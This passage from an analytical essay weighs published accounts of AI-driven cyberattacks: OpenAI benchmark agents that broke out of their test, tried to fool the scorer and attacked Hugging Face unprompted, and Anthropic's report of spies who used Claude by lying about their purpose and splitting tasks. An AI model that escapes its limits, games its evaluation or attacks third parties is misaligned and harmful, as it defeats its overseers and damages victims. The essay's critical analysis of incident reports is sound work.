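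After that, the agents mostly worked as human intruders do in cloud systems, stealing a credential, seeing what it opened and looking for a better one. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, found some of the tools they used. Its *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes 510 files from two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents had stored tools and stolen data. The files show that the agents gained full control of a host machine by three independent routes. This took persistence and some adaptation, but no new technique.

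The last row relies only on OpenAI's account and describes a step that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Agents on OpenAI's network noticed that their machine ran a version of Linux with a recently published flaw. They fetched the public exploit and modified it to work there. This grade is more certain than most because OpenAI could see that the agents fetched the exploit rather than working it out themselves. The SANS writer and McKerchar published their verdicts before OpenAI disclosed this step, so it gives their view of the methods some independent support.

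### Discovering a flaw and reproducing one

Hundreds of agents used the first flaw at Hugging Face, but only one is known to have discovered it. Wijk and colleagues traced the discovery to an agent that had also found working credentials the day before. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it on the message board, and hundreds of others then turned to Hugging Face. The flaw's wide use reflected how well the agents shared their work, but an investigator who saw only the victim's logs might have concluded that hundreds of agents could find such a flaw.

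The distinction between finding a flaw and using a known one also applies to the two models in the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the attack to the internal model. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent reproduced the template injection and ran code on a different worker, but Hugging Face's systems denied its attempts to get further. Another took a credential from the message board and read ten protected rows of a dataset. These actions don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol could have found the flaws itself.

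GPT-5.6 Sol made none of the discoveries, but that doesn't show it couldn't have. If the attack depended on four discoveries and the two models were equally good at making them, the internal model, with 95% of the agents, would still have made all four about 81% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). An analyst should therefore expect no discoveries from GPT-5.6 Sol whether or not it was the weaker model.

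On 19 July a third model, also internal, regained administrator access to OpenAI's package server by using keys and code that agents had left there after the earlier attacks. This step would look like new skill to anyone who didn't know where those files came from.

The group's actions are also poor evidence of what any one agent could do. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents together reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, however long it ran. Some agents coordinated others and assigned them tasks, and some risked failing their own test by running experiments to get information for the rest.

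HiddenLayer, which had only the files, described an attacker with "immense capability but with limited memory and no coherent strategy". The agents had built the same chain of credentials at least three times. They had also guessed file names in sequence when a single directory listing would have shown the names. HiddenLayer suggested several explanations, including short memories, test machines that kept resetting and many copies of a model working at once. The transcripts show that there were many copies and that machines did reset. The repetition therefore seems to have come from hundreds of copies working, often without information about what the others had done, more than from a single attacker's poor memory.

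The attack was fast mainly because many agents worked in parallel and made little effort to hide. HiddenLayer's files cover eight hours and 36 minutes, and the company estimates that a human team would normally have spread the same work over weeks or months. If 500 agents worked for that whole period, they worked about 4,300 hours in total, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. Human intruders also spend some of those weeks inactive to avoid notice, which these agents did not do.

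### How the four verdicts hold up

Nothing in the table contradicts McKerchar's view of the methods, or the claim that the attack was loud and that existing detection caught it. Hugging Face's own monitoring raised the alarm, and the agents had left live credentials in repositories that anyone could open. McKerchar also called the incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and OpenAI's later admissions strongly support this. An internal team had noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the benchmark, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

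The SANS writer's claim about autonomy has the best evidence, because outside researchers read the agents' reasoning and found no person directing the attack. However, the writer says the agents pursued a goal they were "never told to pursue offensively", when OpenAI had told them to attack software. The instructions limited them to one specified flaw in a test program, and nobody had mentioned Hugging Face. The agents chose the victim and the route themselves.

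OpenAI is right about the flaws, and its word "unprecedented" is defensible if it refers to how the agents worked together, though it would be wrong as a description of their techniques. The company calls this the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorisation. The coordination belongs in the record as a separate finding, like the unusual combination of steps at RubyGems, because no grade in the table covers it.

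Willison's phrase "very sophisticated" fits only some parts of the attack. HiddenLayer found that the operation used both properly constructed encryption and a crude eight-line program for stealing credentials on the same day, and concluded that nobody should infer an attacker's ability from a sample of its tools. Willison also concluded that the best models without guardrails "will find an exploit if there is one to be found". That goes further than the evidence, since HiddenLayer reports that most of what the agents tried failed, and Wijk and colleagues never saw them achieve their real aim of fooling the scorer.

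Hugging Face's own explanation of what had changed, quoted in Willison's post, is more modest. The company wrote that AI agents let an attacker test many more paths and replace failed ones faster, so ordinary weaknesses do defenders more harm. This matches HiddenLayer's finding that the agents could sustain a level of wasted effort that no human team could. The company's explanation covers speed and harm, but not who found the unknown flaws.

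### Whether the disclosure was marketing

The SANS Internet Storm Center advised discounting OpenAI's disclosure as marketing, which was sensible in July, when only the two companies had described the attack. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins more bluntly called the announcement PR first and "a mea culpa second".

OpenAI's first statement was too favorable to the company in saying that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the later technical report, the alert of 19 July concerned activity on OpenAI's own network. It came six days after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion and three days after Hugging Face had announced it.

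Since then, other people have corroborated most of the main claims:

| Claim | Evidence from outside OpenAI | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's logs, and files that HiddenLayer's monitoring found during the incident | The files alone can't prove who made them |
| The package server's flaws were unknown | JFrog's confirmation and published advisories | JFrog looks better if its flaws were hard to find |
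| No person directed the attack | Transcripts that METR and Redwood read | OpenAI supplied the transcripts and set the dates |
| Agents adapted a public exploit on 19 July | None published in detail | Depends on OpenAI's account |

HiddenLayer's files are especially useful because they date from before OpenAI connected itself with the attack, so OpenAI's publicity can't have influenced them. The METR and Redwood report is less independent. OpenAI could remove non-public information from it, although the researchers say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they note it. They also say that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, which affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

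OpenAI's technical report is also more believable than the company's first statement because much of it is embarrassing. It reveals that staff saw warning signs for weeks and let the tests continue, which a company that only wanted to advertise a powerful model had no need to disclose. The report still has some advertising value, since a company can admit that it contained a model poorly and still impress readers with what the model did. An analyst can now accept the report's account of the main events but discount phrases such as "state-of-the-art", because none of the outside evidence was designed to test them.

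### What the case says about criminals

OpenAI ran the models with their usual safeguards off or reduced, so a criminal with an ordinary account would not get the same help. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also reports that the company's automatic reviewer, which checks an agent's riskier actions in some products, would have flagged many of the models' dangerous actions. Criminals who run open-weight models themselves can avoid these protections, and OpenAI expects such models to reach comparable ability soon.

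The test also pushed the agents towards extreme measures in ways that an ordinary crime would not. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents that reasoned longest were the most likely to join the board. That pressure matters for predicting how often a model will attack someone unprompted, but much less for predicting criminal use, because a criminal supplies the intention and needs only the model's ability.

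Few criminals could afford the same resources. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 found the message board. JFrog wrote that the full chain of events used 3 million hours of time on GPUs, the chips that run AI models. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $6 million, or 1,200 times the estimated $5,000 cost of the Cairn campaign. JFrog gives no breakdown, and much of the work presumably had nothing to do with Hugging Face, so $6 million is a poor estimate of the cost of the intrusion itself. It is still a reason not to assume that anyone with a subscription could repeat the intrusion.

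In other respects, criminals would have an easier job. They start on the open internet, so they would not need to escape from OpenAI's network, the step that used the best-confirmed zero-day. They could also attack their target from the start, whereas these agents spent days trying to trick a scorer and came to Hugging Face as a side project. According to Axios, Michael Dalton of OpenAI told the Black Hat security conference that attackers would soon use such groups of agents deliberately.

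Those attackers would probably care more about being caught. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, less than three days after they first got in. Attackers who wanted to stay longer would have to stop their agents from flooding the network with repeated attempts and leaving stolen credentials in public, and would probably lose some of the speed that made this attack remarkable.

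## Weighing a published claim and stating a verdict

Most attacks that involve AI, unlike the intrusion at Hugging Face, have only one published account, and it usually comes from a company with an interest in how readers interpret it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group of spies it calls GTG-1002 had used its Claude Code agent to do most of the work of breaking into companies and government agencies. Anthropic did not publish the logs, so readers had to decide how far to trust the only source.

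### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions. VentureBeat, which interviewed Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, reported four.

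A human operator entered a target. The attackers' software then gave Claude one small technical task at a time, under the pretence that a security firm was testing defences. Claude mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploit code, tried stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of what to take.

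In a summary post with the same title, Anthropic estimated "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". The company uses "campaign" both for the whole operation and for the work against one target. People could have made as many as 180 critical decisions across the 30 targets if Anthropic meant one target, but about six at most if it meant the whole operation.

The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools such as network scanners and password crackers. Claude also made things up, such as credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

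### What the 80–90% could be a percentage of

Most headlines about the campaign said AI did 80–90% of the work, a figure Anthropic never defines. In the full report, Anthropic credits the AI with 80–90% of "tactical operations" and people with 10–20% of "total effort". In the summary post, the AI's share is 80–90% of "the campaign". PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* pointed out the mismatch and said it was unclear whether it was only a rewording. The difference might matter, because "tactical" leaves out choosing the targets and building the attack software, which people did.

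Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave two more versions under oath in December 2025. Both are in the House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Graham spoke of an estimated 80–90% of the work "that previously required humans to do". In his written statement, he referred to 80–90% of "campaign tasks".

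Anthropic's report includes two worked examples, one of breaking in and one of copying a database. Both list what Claude did, what people did and how long each took. Readers can use them to try out several definitions.

| What to count | Claude | People | Claude's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the break-in | 14 | 2 | 88% |
| Steps in the database theft | 9 | 2 | 82% |
| Time on the break-in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 86–99% |
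| Time on the database theft | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 86–99% |
| Approvals in both examples | 0 | 2 | 0% |

Counting steps gives results inside the published range, and Graham's phrase "campaign tasks" also suggests a count. Anthropic may have reached its figure this way, or the match may be a coincidence. Anthropic groups Claude's 14 steps in the break-in under five headings, and counting those headings instead would give a lower figure, since five tasks against two is five out of seven, or 71%.

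Counting steps or hours also credits the AI with wasted work. Claude's share presumably includes its work against the 26 or so organisations it failed to enter, and the results it invented. A less capable agent that made more failed attempts could have had a larger share.

Graham also estimated that Claude, under one operator, did the work of a ten-person team. An AI that does 90% of the work alongside one operator replaces nine people as productive as that operator, while one that does 80% replaces only four. Replacing ten would require the AI to do 91%, so Graham's estimate fits only the top of Anthropic's range.

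### The critics and the replies

Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes the independent researcher Kevin Beaumont as saying that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here". Beaumont is right about the tools, and Anthropic agrees. Its report describes the attackers' own software as "focused on integration rather than novel capabilities" and says the novelty was in orchestration, the way Claude linked the stages of an attack. Graham later testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques.

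Ars Technica adds that defenders can already detect such tools easily. It also says many researchers compare AI with Metasploit, a decades-old toolkit of ready-made attacks that was useful but didn't transform hacking. The comparison holds for the methods but not necessarily for autonomy, because a person using Metasploit normally reads the result of each step and picks the next one, and Anthropic says Claude took over that work.

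Both sides understate how hard it is to establish how much of that job Claude took over. Anthropic writes that Claude split complex attacks into small tasks, but also that the framework's "orchestration logic" kept track of the attack and managed the move from one phase to the next. If that logic was ordinary code, people had fixed the order of the phases in advance, and Claude chose only the steps within each phase. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called the operation "a hybrid model" and said existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, told the same outlet that the attacks were trivial but the largely self-driven orchestration was frightening.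 They agree about the techniques but differ on how much Claude decided, which the session records could settle.

Ars Technica also asks what the automation was worth if so few attacks succeeded. Four of the 30 succeeded, or about 13%, which is slightly better than the one in 12 for the Cairn campaign against websites, and GTG-1002's targets were presumably better defended. But nobody knows how many of the 30 a human team would have entered, so the rate is not evidence for or against uplift. Getting into four large organisations could be a very good result for a spy agency.

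Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, didn't believe attackers could get so much out of models that frustrate everyone else. "Why do the models give these attackers what they want 90% of the time?" he asked. He misread the figure, which is Claude's share of the work, not the share of requests it obeyed. Anthropic says Claude cooperated because the attackers lied about their purpose and spread innocent-looking tasks over many accounts. Michael Coates, another witness at the hearing, cited a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten professional testers on a live network. That result makes Anthropic's account more plausible for late 2025, though it isn't evidence of what GTG-1002 did. Tentler's request to see logs was reasonable, and checking them is still the best test.

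Other critics objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who posts as Kostas T calling the report "90% Flex 10% Value". A security specialist known as djnn wrote that a threat report should help other organisations find the same attack on their networks, and that little in this one was verifiable. Graham testified that Anthropic had shared technical indicators with partners, including other AI labs. Those partners could then look for the group, but the public still couldn't check the report's claims.

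But indicators would have proved less than the critics implied. An address or a file fingerprint can show that the same intruder entered two networks, but not whether Claude or a person chose the next step. Only Anthropic's provider logs could show that, so the company could best judge how autonomously Claude had acted, and outsiders had to rely on its account.

### What later evidence added

A correction slightly weakened the account within a day. The summary post had claimed "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic changed on 14 November to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The original rate was hundreds of times too high. The full report still argues that the tempo "proves" the use of an autonomous model, but any program can send several requests a second.

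The hearing added reasons for blaming China that were missing from the November report. Graham said the attackers' system for hiding their traffic provided technical evidence, the targets matched China's known interests, and the operators kept Chinese working hours, with breaks for lunch and national holidays. These are standard clues, although an impostor could fake the hours.

The lunch breaks also matter for autonomy. Graham's statement doesn't make clear whether Claude kept working while the operators were away. If it did, the pattern supports Anthropic's claim, but if it stopped whenever they went to eat, the campaign depended on people more than "largely autonomous" suggests.

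MITRE has since given the campaign its own entry in ATT&CK, with about two dozen techniques. Every technique cites Anthropic's account, and the descriptions closely follow its wording, so the entry isn't independent confirmation. MITRE is more cautious about the culprit, describing a "likely" link to China. In one place it goes further than Anthropic by filing the attackers' servers under compromised infrastructure, although Anthropic describes only dedicated testing systems and doesn't say the group had hijacked them.

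Anthropic's own follow-up, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), compares GTG-1002 with other attackers, using data from 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious hacking. GTG-1002 used 30 ATT&CK techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers, yet its risk score was 100 out of 100. The researchers attribute the score to orchestration, for which ATT&CK has no entry. If they are right, MITRE could list every technique correctly and still miss what was new.

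The score is not separate evidence of autonomy, because the company designed it and one of its three components is how much the model contributed to the harm. The same study has a simpler and more useful figure, which is that only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for lateral movement. By Anthropic's records, then, GTG-1002 did something few other attackers did.

By September 2026 Anthropic was claiming that the way GTG-1002 worked had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also calls the November 2025 campaign "suspected state-sponsored", whereas the original report called the group state-sponsored without qualification. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. It may have become less sure, or it may have adopted a more careful house style.

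None of these later accounts adds a named victim or a published log. The OALABS records and RAND's retest make it more plausible that an agent can do this kind of work. But RAND's agents ran on newer models, and neither source contains information about GTG-1002 itself.

The story became exaggerated as people repeated it. *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Lee's commentary for the training organisation SANS on the hearing, refers to about 30 US targets, whereas Anthropic had written of targets around the world. One congressman at the hearing described attacks with "little to no human interaction". VentureBeat attributes quotations such as "10-15 skilled operators" to Anthropic's report, which doesn't contain them. The headline of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) was closer to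 the evidence, calling the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous".

### Which way each party leans

An AI developer has reasons to exaggerate what its model did and how well the company caught it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic also wanted tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, and Graham used the hearing to argue for keeping them out of Chinese hands. But reporting an incident also means admitting that criminals got past the developer's safeguards, which gives it a reason to understate what happened.

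Anthropic was partly a victim too, and victims tend to describe the intruder as skilled. When Graham was asked why detection took about two weeks, he stressed how well-resourced and sophisticated the attackers were. As evidence, he cited a private network for hiding their traffic, many accounts, and a false story for the model. On Buchanan's scales, that is good operational security, but it doesn't make the break-ins themselves sophisticated. Victims who aren't required to disclose anything can also simply say nothing.

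Security vendors profit from alarm, particularly if they sell AI defences. Bob Rudis of the security firm GreyNoise said that the campaign "doesn't expand the threat model in a meaningful way" and that hype is good for business. He may well be right about both, but a vendor can also profit from saying that nothing has changed if its existing products work well against familiar methods.

Critics lean towards saying that nothing is new, because debunking a famous company earns attention and practitioners who get poor results from AI tend to assume that everyone does. LeCun suspected Anthropic's motive, but he worked for a competitor that had released open models, so he had a corresponding motive of his own. These motives don't prove anyone wrong, but they are a reason to give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. Anthropic's admissions that Claude invented results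 and that the techniques were old are more convincing than its use of the word "unprecedented", and a critic who concedes that orchestration was new is more convincing than one who concedes nothing.

### How intelligence analysts word a conclusion

American intelligence agencies also have to draw conclusions from incomplete sources that have a stake in the outcome. Their analytic standards, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015), require analysts to describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from their own assumptions and judgements, consider alternatives, and explain when a judgement has changed. AI developers don't have to follow these standards, but readers can apply them to a developer's report.

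The directive defines "likely" as a probability of 55–80%, "very likely" as 80–95%, and "almost certain" as 95–99%. Confidence is separate and depends on the quality of the evidence. For example, a person who has tossed a coin ten thousand times can be highly confident that the chance of heads is about 50%, while a person who has heard one rumour of a break-in may think it 90% likely but have low confidence in that estimate. The directive tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

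*A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, defines three levels of confidence for hacking cases. High confidence means the evidence is beyond a reasonable doubt and leaves no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, with only circumstantial support for any alternative. Low confidence means more than half of the evidence points one way but significant gaps remain. The guide advises analysts to break an attribution into separate judgements, such as who did it and whether a government ordered it, and to say what they don't know.

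Anthropic stated high confidence only that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. It gave no confidence level for the 80–90% figure, and readers could easily assume that "high confidence" covered the whole report. The security firm Volexity was more careful in October 2025 about a different China-linked group. The Stack reports that it had "a high degree of confidence" that the group used language models, but warned that no single piece of evidence could prove it and named the signs it relied on, including nonsensical decisions and the pace of the campaigns.

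Separating evidence from inference also helps when reading Anthropic's account. Part of its evidence is that attackers fed Claude far more data than it wrote back, from which Anthropic infers that Claude was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to a person. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if an attacker's script controlled the process and asked Claude to label each record. An analyst using Heuer's method of competing hypotheses would list both explanations.

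### One sweeping claim as four findings

Anthropic said it believed the campaign was the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale and "largely executed without human intervention". That sentence combines several claims that rest on evidence of different quality. An analyst could replace it with these findings:

| Aspect | Finding | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | The attackers almost certainly used known kinds of attack | High | Anthropic had an interest in claiming more and testified to this, and its critics agree |
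| Skill | Claude was likely able to exploit weaknesses in a few large organisations, though not reliably | Low | Anthropic identifies neither the victims nor the specific flaws, and most attempts failed |
| Pace | Claude very likely searched networks and sorted data faster than people could by hand | Moderate | Anthropic's logs can show this, but nobody timed a human team or ordinary scripts on the same targets |
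| Autonomy | Claude likely chose most of the small steps between human approvals | Moderate | Anthropic has the right records and told a broadly consistent story under oath, but hasn't published them |

The finding on method covers only the general kind of attack. Anthropic describes Claude writing its own code to exploit a flaw in a target's system. That step was a new instance of a known class of attack if nobody had already reported the flaw, and closer to an adapted exploit if somebody had. The report doesn't include enough detail to tell which.

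The confidence rating for autonomy is the hardest to decide. Some analysts would reduce it to low because the attackers' own software may have made some of the choices that Anthropic credits to Claude. One complete session record from a successful intrusion could raise or lower the rating. The finding omits a percentage because readers could not check a precise figure without a definition of what it measures.

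The verdict also omits the word "first", because Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only the use of its own models, and "first documented" means only that nobody had published an earlier case. The attribution to China would need a separate line, with Anthropic's stated confidence and Graham's reasons, because a different culprit wouldn't change any of the four findings.

### What a report should disclose, and what it can hold back

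Critics of the GTG-1002 report mainly wanted information for defenders. djnn listed domain names, file fingerprints, the tools used, the ATT&CK techniques, the kind of data stolen and recommendations for protection. The American standards add the quality of the sources, the alternatives considered and the gaps. To judge whether a capability was new, a reader also needs:

- what any percentage is a percentage of, and who counted
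- how many targets the attacker tried and how many attempts failed
- each point where a person chose, approved or corrected something
- the model's version, its tools and the safeguards in force
- whether each flaw was already public, and how the AI found it
- which claims someone outside the company has checked

There are good reasons not to publish everything. Victims may not want to be named, and a detailed description of their systems could invite another attack. Publishing the exact prompts that deceived a model would help other people deceive it. If a company reveals how it spotted an attacker, the attacker will change the behaviour that exposed them. The police may also want silence while they investigate. A software flaw should stay private until the software's maker has fixed it.

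Few of those reasons apply to definitions, counts and confidence levels. Anthropic could have explained its 80–90% figure in one sentence without helping any attacker. It could also have let outsiders read the sensitive records privately and publish their conclusions, as OpenAI later did with METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face intrusion.

Anthropic's reporting has improved. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, writes that security experts largely applauded the company's September 2026 report, which includes indicators of compromise. The report still gives no overall figures for misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, so readers can't use them to estimate what typical misuse looks like.

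Demanding more from companies could discourage them from disclosing attacks, because most of them can simply say nothing. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, warned that some news coverage would blame Claude without mentioning that people knew about the attacks only because Anthropic had investigated them. "If we don't incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they'll stop", he wrote. Legal protection is one incentive. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields American companies from some liability when they share information about threats, but it was weeks from expiring at the time of the December hearing.

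Sharing information privately with governments helps only if someone there can check the claims. When a congressman asked how much the Department of Homeland Security and its cyber agency could see of such incidents, Graham said he wasn't familiar with the specifics.
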